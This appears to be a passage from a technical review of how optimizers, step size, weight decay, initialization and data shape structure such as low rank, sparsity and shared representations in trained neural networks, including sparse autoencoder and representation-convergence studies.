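The data differ too. The trained network had only one skull to learn from, so nothing in its data showed that the mouth and eyes can vary separately. The evolved network separated them without a large set of examples, which Kumar and colleagues find remarkable, but its ancestors produced a long series of variations, and people selected among them at every step. That selection may have favoured networks in which changing a weight changes only one thing.

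Later work shows that the contrast is not absolute. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the remaining weights with Adam. Many of the resulting units were symmetric, though the order was only partial. They then started from a dense network and repeatedly removed units that closely resembled others in the same layer, retraining as they went. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and also produced more regular units. They scored networks by the share of weights that can be disturbed while a vision-language model still recognizes the object. Networks pruned to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, so having few connections was not enough. For each image, the score peaked at a particular depth.

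Do and colleagues argue that compositional solutions make up a shrinking share of all solutions as networks get wider, but their upper bound on this share doesn't support the argument in every case. For two layers and three basic parts, the bound is W(W − 1)(W − 2)/W³, where W is the width. It rises from 0.56 at width 6 to 0.95 at width 60, so the share could still be large in wide networks. They also use the bound to argue that almost all solutions are compositional at the smallest workable size, but an upper bound can't show that a share is large.

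Changing the objective also helps. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) train a second network to compress and reconstruct the first network's activations, and penalize the first network when the reconstruction is poor. With this penalty, gradient descent produced more regular units on Picbreeder images. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the penalty and weight decay generalized in about one-twelfth as many steps as one trained with weight decay alone (medians over eight runs). As in the experiments of Dorrell and colleagues, the structure appeared when the objective included a term that favoured it.

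Evolution doesn't always produce networks with cleanly separated parts either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) repeats Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of people. One of the resulting networks draws a skull. Changing its weights mostly left the skull recognizable, but the network's parts did not correspond to features such as the mouth or eyes.

### Does the skull predict anything about large models?

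Kumar and colleagues look for signs of fracture in the behaviour of large models. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed all three times with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. In 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's. If a model had one procedure for adding, or one for attaching a thumb, changing the object should not affect whether it succeeds.

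These failures are consistent with the hypothesis but don't establish it, because a model could use a single adding procedure and still go wrong earlier, when it extracts the numbers from an unusual sentence. GPT-4 answered the animal question correctly, and Kumar and colleagues respond that the fracture may persist beneath correct behaviour, as in the skull. That is possible, but then better behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, so a test has to examine the internal computation. Kumar and colleagues cite some evidence of this kind from other researchers, who found that a transformer trained on the board game Othello tracks the board partly through many narrow rules about particular squares, and that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

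Two differences also suggest that large models will reuse parts more than the skull network did. First, addition appears in a huge number of contexts in a language model's training data, and in the routing task, shared pathways had a greater advantage when they covered more routes. Second, transformers apply the same weights at every position in a text, whereas the skull network had to learn any sharing between left and right. However, the race results require small initial weights and, in the routing task, gates that already direct each input to the right place. Nobody has shown that the training of a large language model satisfies either condition.

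As a more direct experiment, Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls, then four, then eight, to see whether symmetry appears in its hidden layers. They did not run this experiment. They also expect fracture to be worst on subjects with little training data, where even a network that reuses parts elsewhere may have learned only special cases.

### How much gradient descent contributes

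To isolate the effect of the training rule, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) keeps the routing task and architecture fixed. It compares stochastic gradient descent with spectral gradient descent, which sets all the nonzero singular values of each update to 1. Spectral descent is a simplified form of Muon, an optimizer that developers have begun to use for language models. In a linear network, spectral descent learns all the modes at the same speed instead of learning the strongest first.

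The network had seven input and seven output domains and was trained on two outputs for each input, or 14 of the 49 routes. Ordinary gradient descent and spectral descent both fitted these 14. The network trained by gradient descent also solved the other 35, and its hidden layer had a rank of about four, which is all the task requires. The network trained by spectral descent failed on most untrained routes, and its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank. Gradient descent succeeded with only 29% of the routes, so the 40% threshold isn't universal. The 14 routes form a single ring that connects every domain, which may have helped, much as linking tasks makes modules identifiable in the work of Schug and colleagues.

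In this task, many hidden layers fit the trained routes, and neither the data nor the gates determine which one forms. Gradient descent selects a shared one because shared directions grow faster, though large initial weights or equalized updates remove this effect. Gradient descent does not favour separate modules in a comparable way. The separate codes in the work of Dorrell and colleagues required non-negative activations, a penalty on activity, and data in which the factors reach their extremes together. In the skull network, which had one image to learn and no such penalty, gradient descent produced neither reuse nor separation.

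## Experiments that vary the training settings

In the routing task, replacing gradient descent with spectral descent while keeping the data and architecture the same raised the rank of the hidden layer. Researchers have run similar comparisons for most other training settings. The results can be hard to interpret because changing one setting often changes the effective value of another.

### Output scale and initial weights

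In *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024) divided their networks' outputs by a constant γ, which ranged from 0.00001 to 100,000. Chizat and colleagues had multiplied by α instead, so a small γ acts like a large α and gives lazy training, while a large γ gives rich training. The networks included ResNet-18 and vision transformers (which apply attention to patches of an image), and every training step used a fresh batch of images.

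The main confound is the step size. Suppose a chain of five linear layers has one unit per layer and every weight starts at 1. Training has to bring the change in its output, divided by γ, to 1. With γ = 0.001, each weight has to grow by only 0.02%, and gradient descent becomes unstable above a step size of about 0.0000004. With γ = 1,000, each weight has to grow about fourfold, and the limit is about 6.3. Using the same step size for both would either make the lazy network diverge or leave the rich one almost untrained. Atanasov and colleagues therefore searched for a suitable step size at each γ.

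At large γ, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly, sometimes in several steps. These steps appeared in fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. During the first plateau, before the loss fell, the similarities between the last hidden layer's activations on different examples came to match which examples shared a label. Above some threshold, a larger γ mainly lengthened the plateau, and the trained networks had similar outputs. These results extend the evidence for learning in stages to realistic networks, but they are only indirect evidence for low rank because they concern timing and agreement with the labels.

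Petrini and co-workers (2022) had found that a large γ makes networks trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset perform worse on new data. With fresh data, Atanasov and colleagues found that large γ did as well as γ = 1 or better if training lasted long enough. In shorter runs, performance fell at the largest values. The disagreement may therefore come from overfitting to repeated data, but comparing networks after a fixed number of steps can also make large γ look worse than it is.

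*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, a thesis on the singular values of trained networks, reports a small test in which the size of the initial weights had a weaker effect. The test trained a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 with its standard initial weights multiplied by factors from 0.001 to 1. With smaller initial weights, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers lined up slightly better, the direction predicted by theories of deep linear networks.

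### Step size and gradient noise

A large step size can stop the loss from falling without making training diverge. Suppose a network with one weight θ outputs θ² and should output 1, with a loss of ¼(1 − θ²)². With a step size of 1.2, θ eventually alternates between about 0.73 and 1.14, on either side of the correct value. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2022), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, prove that a similar model keeps bouncing this way when each step uses a random example.

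The noise in the gradient stays high while the loss is high, because each example's gradient is proportional to its error. In a diagonal linear network with total weights uv, the noise changes u in proportion to v and v in proportion to u. Random multiplicative changes like these tend to shrink a quantity. For example, a number multiplied by 1.5 ten times and by 0.5 ten times, in any order, ends at about 6% of its original size. The gradient restores only the weights needed to fit the data. Pillaud-Vivien and co-workers (2022) proved for a similar noisy process that the unneeded weights shrink exponentially towards zero if the data come from a sufficiently sparse rule. Lowering the step size afterwards removes the remaining noise. Large steps can therefore produce sparse weights without an extremely small initialization.

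For other architectures, Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise reduces the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The derivatives for a ReLU unit's weights are nonzero only on inputs that activate the unit, so this would favour units that are active on few inputs. But these squared derivatives are the same as the curvature in Peng and co-workers' flat-minimum argument, so the same objection about the outgoing weights applies.

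Their experiments on networks of increasing complexity support the conjecture. In one, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 12% or 35%, depending on the step size and its schedule. That experiment also used weight decay, which shrinks the weights at each step by an amount proportional to the step size, so the noise may not account for the whole difference. Barsbey and co-workers (2025) also report that large step sizes made their networks easier to compress and more robust to misleading features. The evidence on alignment between layers is less clear. The thesis tested three step sizes on a small network. According to its text, alignment was best at the middle step size, but according to the figure's caption, alignment increased steadily with step size.

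Batch size acts partly through the same noise. In the analysis by Andriushchenko and colleagues, only the step size divided by the batch size matters, so halving the batch is like doubling the step. Gradient noise tends to pull training towards simpler subnetworks, which Chen and colleagues call stochastic collapse. But Galanti and colleagues found that batch size had little effect on the rank of weight matrices unless they also used weight decay. These results don't directly contradict each other, since a layer can have few active units and still have full rank. They suggest, though, that noise alone is a poor explanation for low-rank weights.

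### Weight decay and depth

In the thesis, stronger weight decay lowered the effective rank of the weight matrices in four kinds of network: an image classifier (VGG-16), an image generator, a speech recognizer and a 12-layer transformer language model. Many of these networks still reached a low training loss until the decay was strong enough to make the weights collapse.

After training, the experimenters removed the smaller half of the singular values from every matrix except the last. This changed the loss less in networks trained with stronger weight decay, which suggests that the networks with lower-rank matrices also relied less on the smaller singular values. The decay coefficients are not comparable across the four networks, because VGG-16 used SGD with momentum and the others used AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

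Weight decay isn't always necessary for weights to become low-rank. A transformer trained without decay on 30% of the modular addition table did not develop low-rank weights before training ended. With 90% of the table and no decay, the weights had low rank from early in training, and the network answered unseen pairs correctly. The labels also affect the rank. When a four-layer network had to memorize random labels for CIFAR-10, its middle layers ended with a much higher effective rank than with the true labels. This fits the linear theory, in which the correlations between inputs and outputs determine how many modes the network has to learn.

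Weight decay penalizes the nuclear norm of the product of an attention layer's query and key matrices, as it does for two linear layers. Kobayashi et al. (2024) found that weight decay lowers the rank of these products in transformers, and that the lower rank can harm language modelling. In the thesis, neighbouring matrices lined up most closely in the transformer with the strongest weight decay.

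Adding layers should strengthen the preference for low rank, because the penalty on a singular value then grows more slowly with its size. Jacot's comparison of two-layer and nine-layer classifiers fits this prediction. But Do and colleagues found that regular, reusable units were most common at a particular depth, which differed between images, so greater depth does not strengthen every kind of structure. Depth also changes the limit on the step size. In the chain of linear layers with γ = 1,000, that limit is about 1,000 for two layers and 0.8 for ten.

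### Optimizers and the order of learning

Gradient descent learns strong modes first because they receive larger updates. Spectral descent removes this advantage by giving every unfinished mode an update of size 1. If the weights are aligned with the modes and start near zero, the strengths p and q in the two layers both grow at a constant rate. A mode that is still growing therefore has strength t² at time t, whatever its final strength. Dragutinović and colleagues conclude that a mode finishes at a time proportional to √s, so weak modes finish first. For the three modes used earlier, the times to half strength are:

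| Final strength s | Gradient descent from a₀ = 0.001 | Spectral descent from near zero |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 11.0 | 0.35 |

The two columns use different units of time, so only the order within each is meaningful. At t = 0.5, spectral descent has given all three modes a strength of 0.25, and the stable rank is 3. The stable rank then falls towards 1.07 as the stronger modes keep growing. Gradient descent brings the stable rank close to 1 as soon as it learns the first mode. Both methods end with the same product W₂W₁, so the difference in rank is temporary in this example. The difference can last if training stops early or if the data leave part of the weights undetermined, as the missing routes did in the routing task.

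Adam resembles sign descent more closely than gradient descent. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) compares the two methods on a linear model that predicts the next word from the current one. By Zipf's law, the thousandth most common word is about a thousand times rarer than the most common one. Under gradient descent, the model learns rare words last because the errors after a given word shrink at a rate proportional to that word's frequency, a dependence that sign descent removes.

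To reach a low error on a vocabulary of d words, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows almost in proportion to d, while sign descent with a well-chosen step size needs a number that grows in proportion to √d. For 32,000 words, √d is about 179, although the actual step counts include constant factors. Runs on web text followed the predicted scaling. If word frequencies fell off faster than in Zipf's law, sign descent would scale worse than gradient descent. The model has only one layer, so the result describes the order and speed of learning but doesn't establish whether the weights will have low rank.

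### Does Adam find richer features than SGD?

The choice of optimizer can also change the final weights. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies two-dimensional data in which one class forms a cluster on the left and the other forms two clusters on the right, one above the other. The best boundary between the classes is bent. The paper proves that in a two-layer ReLU network with fixed outgoing weights, gradient flow turns every unit to point left or right, which gives a straight vertical boundary. Under sign descent, the units for the right-hand class point diagonally up or down, which gives a bent boundary. In a wide network, the stable rank of the first layer tends to 1 under gradient flow and 1.5 under sign descent.

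The proofs assume unlimited data and a simplified loss, and the sign descent result covers Adam only without momentum. This result also depends on how the data are oriented. If a unit's gradient is (1, 0.2), sign descent moves the unit along (1, 1), giving the weak vertical feature as much weight as the strong horizontal one. Rotating the data by 45° turns this gradient into (0.57, 0.85). Its signs are still (1, 1), but that is now the direction of the strong feature, so the step ignores the weak one. Adam is therefore not guaranteed to learn more features than gradient descent, even on a rotated copy of the same data.

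Vasudeva and colleagues also compared Adam with SGD on tasks where a simple feature usually predicts the label but is unreliable:

| Task and measure | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a coloured patch: accuracy when the colours are swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| The same task: agreement with a linear classifier | 95.5% | 84% |
| A photo below a digit: accuracy on the worst group of images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
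| The same task after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| An artificial task with yes-or-no inputs: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the second task, the photo always determines the label, while the digit matches the label 95% of the time. The large improvement from retraining the last layer suggests that the network trained with SGD had learned much about the photos but didn't use it to predict the label. In the last task, the researchers compared the optimizers at similar training loss, so a difference in how well they fitted the training data can't explain the gap. Adam also had higher accuracy on the worst group in two other image benchmarks and two text benchmarks.

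Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite in a similar experiment. They added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, at a position that revealed the label, and trained a convolutional network. With SGD, the network relied mainly on the digit's shape for longer than with Muon, and its best accuracy on images without the pixel was higher than with Muon or Adam. The result reversed when they made the pixel brighter.

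The pixel's brightness may explain the disagreement. A brighter pixel has a stronger correlation with the label, so gradient descent learns it earlier. Learning features in order of strength protects the network from a weak misleading feature for a while, but makes it rely on a strong one. Vasudeva and colleagues describe SGD as preferring simple features, but in these experiments strength seems to predict its behaviour better than simplicity does. SGD's advantage in the pixel experiment is also measured at its peak accuracy, and someone without images that lack the pixel would not know when to stop training to get that accuracy.

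### Muon and shared structure in transformers

Developers have used Muon to train large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, so its effect on structure matters beyond small experiments. Dragutinović and colleagues extend the analysis to linear attention, where gradient descent from small weights learns one head at a time. They prove that spectral descent instead grows all heads together if the weights start aligned with the directions of the data. With long inputs, the head for a direction in which the inputs have variance λ finishes growing at a time proportional to λ^(−1/3).

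They then trained a small transformer with two ordinary attention layers to count around a circle of eight numbers, using either SGD or Muon. Each sequence used a fixed step, such as 1, 3, 5, 7 for a step of 2. The training data included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards, and they tested whether the transformer could count backwards in twos. The transformer trained with SGD did this nearly as well as counting forwards in twos, while the one trained with Muon did poorly. The SGD solution had approximately low rank and relied more on one head, whereas the Muon solution used both heads more equally.

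Making the Muon network learn its weights in a planned order helped, but ordering its training data did not. This supports the idea that learning things one after another helps a network find shared structure. The result doesn't show that Muon has the same disadvantage in large language models, where comparing it directly with SGD is difficult because SGD is unstable at that scale.

### The results side by side

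Several rows in this table repeat findings from earlier sections. The last column gives the closest theorem, which often covers a much simpler network than the one used in the experiment.

| Change | Structure affected | Effect | Largest model tested | Predicted by a theorem? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller output scale (larger γ) | Learning in stages | Clearer stages, longer plateaus | Vision transformer | In linear networks |
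| Smaller initial weights | Alignment between layers | Slightly stronger | Small fully connected network | In deep linear networks |
| Larger step size | Sparsity of activations | More sparse | At least ResNet-18 | Only for weights in diagonal networks |
| Smaller batches, with weight decay | Rank of weights | Lower | ResNet-18 | By a loose upper bound |
| Stronger weight decay | Rank of weights | Lower, then collapse | 12-layer transformer | In linear networks |
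| More layers | Bottleneck rank | Lower | Nine-layer network | For the optimum at very large depth |
| Adam instead of SGD | Number of features used | Usually higher, but depends on the data | Benchmark image and text classifiers | In two-layer ReLU networks, without momentum |
| Muon or spectral descent instead of SGD | Order of learning, rank | All modes at once, higher rank | Two-layer transformer | In linear networks and linear attention |

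### Imposing sparsity

Researchers can also impose structure during training. In November 2025, OpenAI published work on transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed everything the model didn't need and examined the remaining circuit. These circuits were smaller than those in ordinary models with similar loss, and often simple enough for a person to follow. However, at a given size, sparser models were worse at predicting text.

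This experiment forces the weights to be sparse, so its finding that sparse networks learn smaller circuits gives no reason to expect sparse weights from ordinary training. If anything, the loss of capability suggests that training would use more connections without that constraint. Weight decay is also a penalty that someone chooses to add, but it penalizes only the size of the weights, not their rank, so a low-rank result has to come from how the layers multiply and what the data require.

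## Observations of large trained models

Experiments that change one training setting at a time need many training runs, which are too expensive for the largest language models. Most of the evidence about these models therefore comes from measuring networks that are already trained. A measurement can show that a structure exists, but on its own it can't show whether training, the data or the architecture produced it.

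### Low rank in weights and in updates

Theories of low rank usually assume tiny initial weights, but large models start with bigger ones. Suppose a layer starts as a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of random numbers, with a largest singular value of about 2 and a stable rank of about 250. If training adds a rank-one matrix with a singular value of 10, the stable rank falls to about 11. If the added singular value is only 1, the stable rank stays near 250 and the weights look almost untrained. In both cases, subtracting the initial weights leaves a rank-one matrix.

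*InRank* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies the total update, the current weights minus the initial ones. For a two-layer linear network with aligned initial weights, it proves that each mode of the update follows the logistic curve of Saxe and colleagues minus its starting value. If modes with s = 4, 1 and 0.25 all start at strength 0.1, their updates after 0.4τ are 1.44, 0.10 and 0.01, so the strongest mode dominates. The argument still needs starting strengths well below s. If 1,000 modes start at strength 1 and fitting the data requires none of them, training has to remove them all, and the update ends with rank 1,000.

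Zhao and colleagues report that updates also grew in this way in transformers and with Adam. In a different kind of test on GPT-2, an early language model, they froze the initial weights, wrote each layer's update as a product of two narrow matrices, and widened these matrices whenever the current rank seemed too small. GPT-2 then predicted text about as well as with full-rank training while using at most 33% of the total ranks. Updates of limited rank are therefore enough for GPT-2, but the method imposed the limit, so the result doesn't show what ordinary training would do. A third of the full rank is also about 250 directions in a layer 768 units wide, which is much more than a handful of modes.

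*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the leading singular vectors of the weights settle earlier in training than the others. It also reports that lottery tickets, sparse parts of a network that train about as well as the whole, keep the full network's leading singular vectors. Both findings fit the idea that training learns strong modes first. But noise in the updates rotates weak singular vectors more easily than strong ones, so the strong ones might settle earlier even if training learned all the modes at once.

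Simon and colleagues cite analyses that found heavy-tailed spectra in trained weight matrices, meaning the singular values fall off gradually, with no clear gap. Such a matrix can have a low stable rank and still be hard to compress. For example, if the k-th singular value of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix is 1/√k, the stable rank is about 7.5. But the best rank-eight approximation keeps only 36% of the sum of the squared singular values, and keeping 90% takes about 470 directions. This may explain how a bias towards low rank can coexist with GPT-2's need for hundreds of directions.

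### Neural collapse with more words than dimensions

A language model is a classifier with one class for each word in its vocabulary. *Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examines whether a language model's last layer shows the neural collapse that theorists derive for ordinary classifiers. The usual proofs don't apply to language models, partly because some words are far more common than others and partly because the same context can precede many different words.

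The second difference rules out complete collapse in a good language model. If "throne" follows two contexts in the training text, collapse would give both contexts the same activations. But if "chair" is likely after only one of them, the activations have to differ for the model to predict different probabilities.

The equal-angle arrangement can't be exact either, because a model like Gemma 2 2B has far more words than dimensions. In any arrangement of its 256,000 word directions in 2,304 dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least 0.021 in absolute value, which is 1.2° from a right angle. This is close to the ideal arrangement, but the cosines between random directions also have a typical size of 0.021, although the worst pair would reach about 0.14. An average angle near 90° is therefore no evidence of collapse, and a useful measurement would have to examine the worst pairs.

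A weaker regularity does seem to extend to large models. In image classifiers, the classes separate more with each layer, often at a regular rate. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by He and Su that each layer of a large language model reduces a measure of prediction error by about the same factor. If each layer left 90% of the error, 32 layers would leave about 3% of it. This law describes the change from layer to layer and doesn't determine the angles at the last layer.

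### Sparse activations without zeros

Theories of activation sparsity mostly concern ReLU units, which output exactly zero for negative inputs. Many current language models instead use smooth functions such as SiLU, which outputs −0.14 for an input of −3. Counting zeros would therefore find almost no sparsity in a model that uses SiLU.

In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) evaluated how robust models are to sparsity in their feedforward layers, the hidden layers that process each position of a text separately. They found common patterns across model families and sizes, and larger models had more potential for sparsity. They also measured language models that generate text by diffusion.

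A network can be robust to sparsity without having few active features. If a layer's activations were normally distributed around zero, setting the half with the smallest magnitudes to zero would remove only 7% of their total squared size. So we should expect some robustness from any network, even one with no sparse features. It is harder to explain this way why robustness grows with model size, because the 7% doesn't depend on the layer's width. But the theories of activation sparsity don't predict how fast it should grow.

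### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Much of the evidence for sparse features in language models comes from sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as sparse sums of learned directions. Each direction has a latent, a unit that indicates how strongly the direction is present. If a person or another model can explain when the latents are active, researchers often conclude that the language model has learned the features those latents represent.

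Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the method on transformers with random weights. They took Pythia, a family of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. In other versions, they randomized everything except the trained word embeddings or used Pythia's actual weights from before training.

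Heap and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on each version and had a language model explain 100 random latents from each one. They scored each explanation by how well the language model could use it to judge whether the marked words in a text were the ones that activated the latent. In many settings, the random transformers scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a word, and the scores fell almost to chance. The gap between trained and random transformers was larger in small models, which agrees with an earlier study that found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

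One possible reason that sparse autoencoders find interpretable latents in randomly initialized transformers is that a random layer can preserve sparse structure in its input. Suppose the input is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of features and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying x by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which has the same sparse features in new directions. Any particular word is rare in text, so a language model's input is already sparse. A latent that responds only to the word "December" is easy to explain, even if the transformer has learned nothing about winter. In toy experiments, random layers also seemed to make some inputs sparser, and Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

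Trained and random transformers did differ on another measurement. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activity over different words, which is 0 bits for a latent that responds to one word and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. The entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models. It tended to be lower in random models, whose features did not become more complex in later layers.

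High average scores don't show that training produced the features, and can't support a derivation of sparse features from gradient descent, because they also occur without gradient descent. If anything, these results suggest that some of the sparsity comes from the text. They don't show that sparse autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in untrained ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that reading. They also don't undermine experiments in which changing a latent changes a trained model's behaviour in the expected way.

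The random transformers also retained some effects of training. Most versions kept the size of the trained weights, and they resembled the trained models more closely than Pythia's actual initial weights did. The result may also depend on language. In an earlier study of transformers that process chess games, sparse autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a useful chess concept need not be rare, so sparsity in the input helps less in chess.

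### Concepts that lie on curves

The circle of months and the arch of years, which follow from word statistics, are hard to represent with a sparse autoencoder because a curve doesn't lie along a single direction. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026). They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one continuous property, such as temperature, colour or day of the week. The activations lay on smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds. Moving the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, which suggests that the model uses this geometry.

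An autoencoder can represent a circle by learning a few directions that span its plane and activating them together, or by tiling the circle with a different direction for each stretch. The sparsity penalty favours tiling, because a single active latent can then represent Wednesday, whereas directions that span the plane usually require two. But tiling a continuous circle takes many latents. With only one active at a time, the autoencoder needs 32 to keep the error below 10% of the radius.

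Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of sparse autoencoder on Llama's activations and analysed those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selected latents reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. Many partly redundant latents together represented each manifold, rather than a compact group or a set of latents that each covered a separate region. Bhalla and colleagues call this dilution. On the manifold for calendar years, some latents responded to the last digit and others carried information about the decade.

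The circular arrangement of the days of the week complicates the evidence for sparsity. Seven latents that each respond to one day describe the circle sparsely, but two coordinates also describe it, and both are nonzero on most days. The autoencoder learns the sparse description because its training penalty favors sparsity. Bhalla and colleagues also argue that curved concepts may explain why two autoencoders trained on the same model often learn different latents, since many sets of latents can cover a circle equally well.

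The latents still contain the geometry, and grouping the ones that tend to be active together or to exclude one another can partly recover it. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the manifolds for temperature and colour this way and found a new one, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They consider the method a workaround, because a latent that responds to several concepts can distort the grouping.

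### Do separately trained models agree?

If the data determine much of a network's structure, networks trained separately on similar data should resemble one another. Simon and colleagues list many cases in which they do. Image classifiers trained on different photo collections learn similar representations, as do networks trained with labels and networks trained without them. Diffusion models with different architectures generate nearly identical images from the same random noise. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some learn from images and others from text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

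*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common scores for the similarity of two models' representations rise with model size even when the representations are unrelated. Linear CKA, one such score, measures how closely the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model match those in the other. If both models have width d and their activations on n inputs are independent noise, linear CKA is still about d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width of 8,192.

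Greater depth makes the problem worse, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. If the similarity score for two unrelated layers has a 5% chance of exceeding some threshold, the chance that at least one of 100 independent comparisons exceeds it is over 99%.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling which image belongs to which caption and repeating the whole calculation, including the choice of the best layers. A similarity counts only if it exceeds the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. If that percentile is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 on a scale where 1 still means perfect agreement.

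They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 captioned images. The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language model's capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all pairs of inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
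| Mutual nearest neighbours | Each input's ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The more capable a language model is, the more its neighbouring inputs overlap with those of vision models, but there is much less evidence that the overall geometry converges. Even among near neighbours, the distances didn't match between models. Gröger and colleagues found the same pattern for video and text. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with a weaker, "Aristotelian" one, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

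The measure that kept its trend is local and uses only which items are near each other, while the other two are global and depend on distances, so comparing them mixes two differences. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) tries to separate these differences by adding a global measure of relations and corresponding measures that take distances into account.

The theorem that optimal representations are linear transformations of one another allows distances to differ, since a linear map can stretch some directions more than others. A low CKA score is therefore compatible with it. However, SVCCA, a measure that allows for linear maps, also lost its trend after correction. This result for images and text doesn't refute the theorem, which compares models with the same kind of objective, but it shows that the theorem can't explain convergence between image and text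 models. Shared statistics in the data are a more plausible cause, which Simon and colleagues mention. That would still leave unexplained why the models share neighbourhoods but not distances, which Gröger and colleagues call the key open question.

### The dispute over frontier models

Critics of Simon and colleagues' paper doubt that a theory of training will explain frontier language models. Some argue that the theory has become mathematically sophisticated but is still hard to connect to these models, and that this suggests the important complexity lies in the data. Others complain that the theory mostly explains facts already known from experiments, and that toy models, such as those of superposition, have led to more useful tools.

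Simon and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection. They expect that building up to language models will take considerable time, but argue that "local theories" of single components are already useful. A good example is the theory of how to choose the step size. With ordinary settings, the best step size falls as a transformer gets wider, so a value tuned on a small model can't be reused for a large one. A set of scaling rules called μP keeps the best step size nearly constant across widths, so it can be tuned on a small model, which takes less compute. Simon and colleagues also point to theoretically motivated optimizers and to scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size, data and compute.

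At least one critic accepts μP as an exception but notes that much of it follows from a toy model of a multilayer linear network. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory behind μP describes very wide networks and doesn't fully account for μP's success at practical widths. More generally, many theorists treat practical networks as noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon and colleagues call this belief the discretization hypothesis and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it.

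μP answers the charge that theory has no practical use, but it says little about the structure inside a trained model. Its rules ensure that a network's internal representations keep changing during training as the network gets wider, instead of becoming lazy. That is a condition for learning any structure, and it leaves open whether the result will be sparse, modular or neither. Attempts to use ideas about internal structure in larger systems have had mixed results. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, making the members of an ensemble represent examples differently improved the features they learned from images. In language modelling, no version of this method did better than an ensemble of independently trained models.

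Some critics want a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues reply that the field needs both that and a theory of how a model learns from the data. The results on random transformers and curved concepts suggest that much of the structure comes from the data. But a theory of the data alone could not have predicted that, in modular addition, a transformer used at most a handful of frequencies while two-layer networks used all of them, even though theorists know the data for that task completely.
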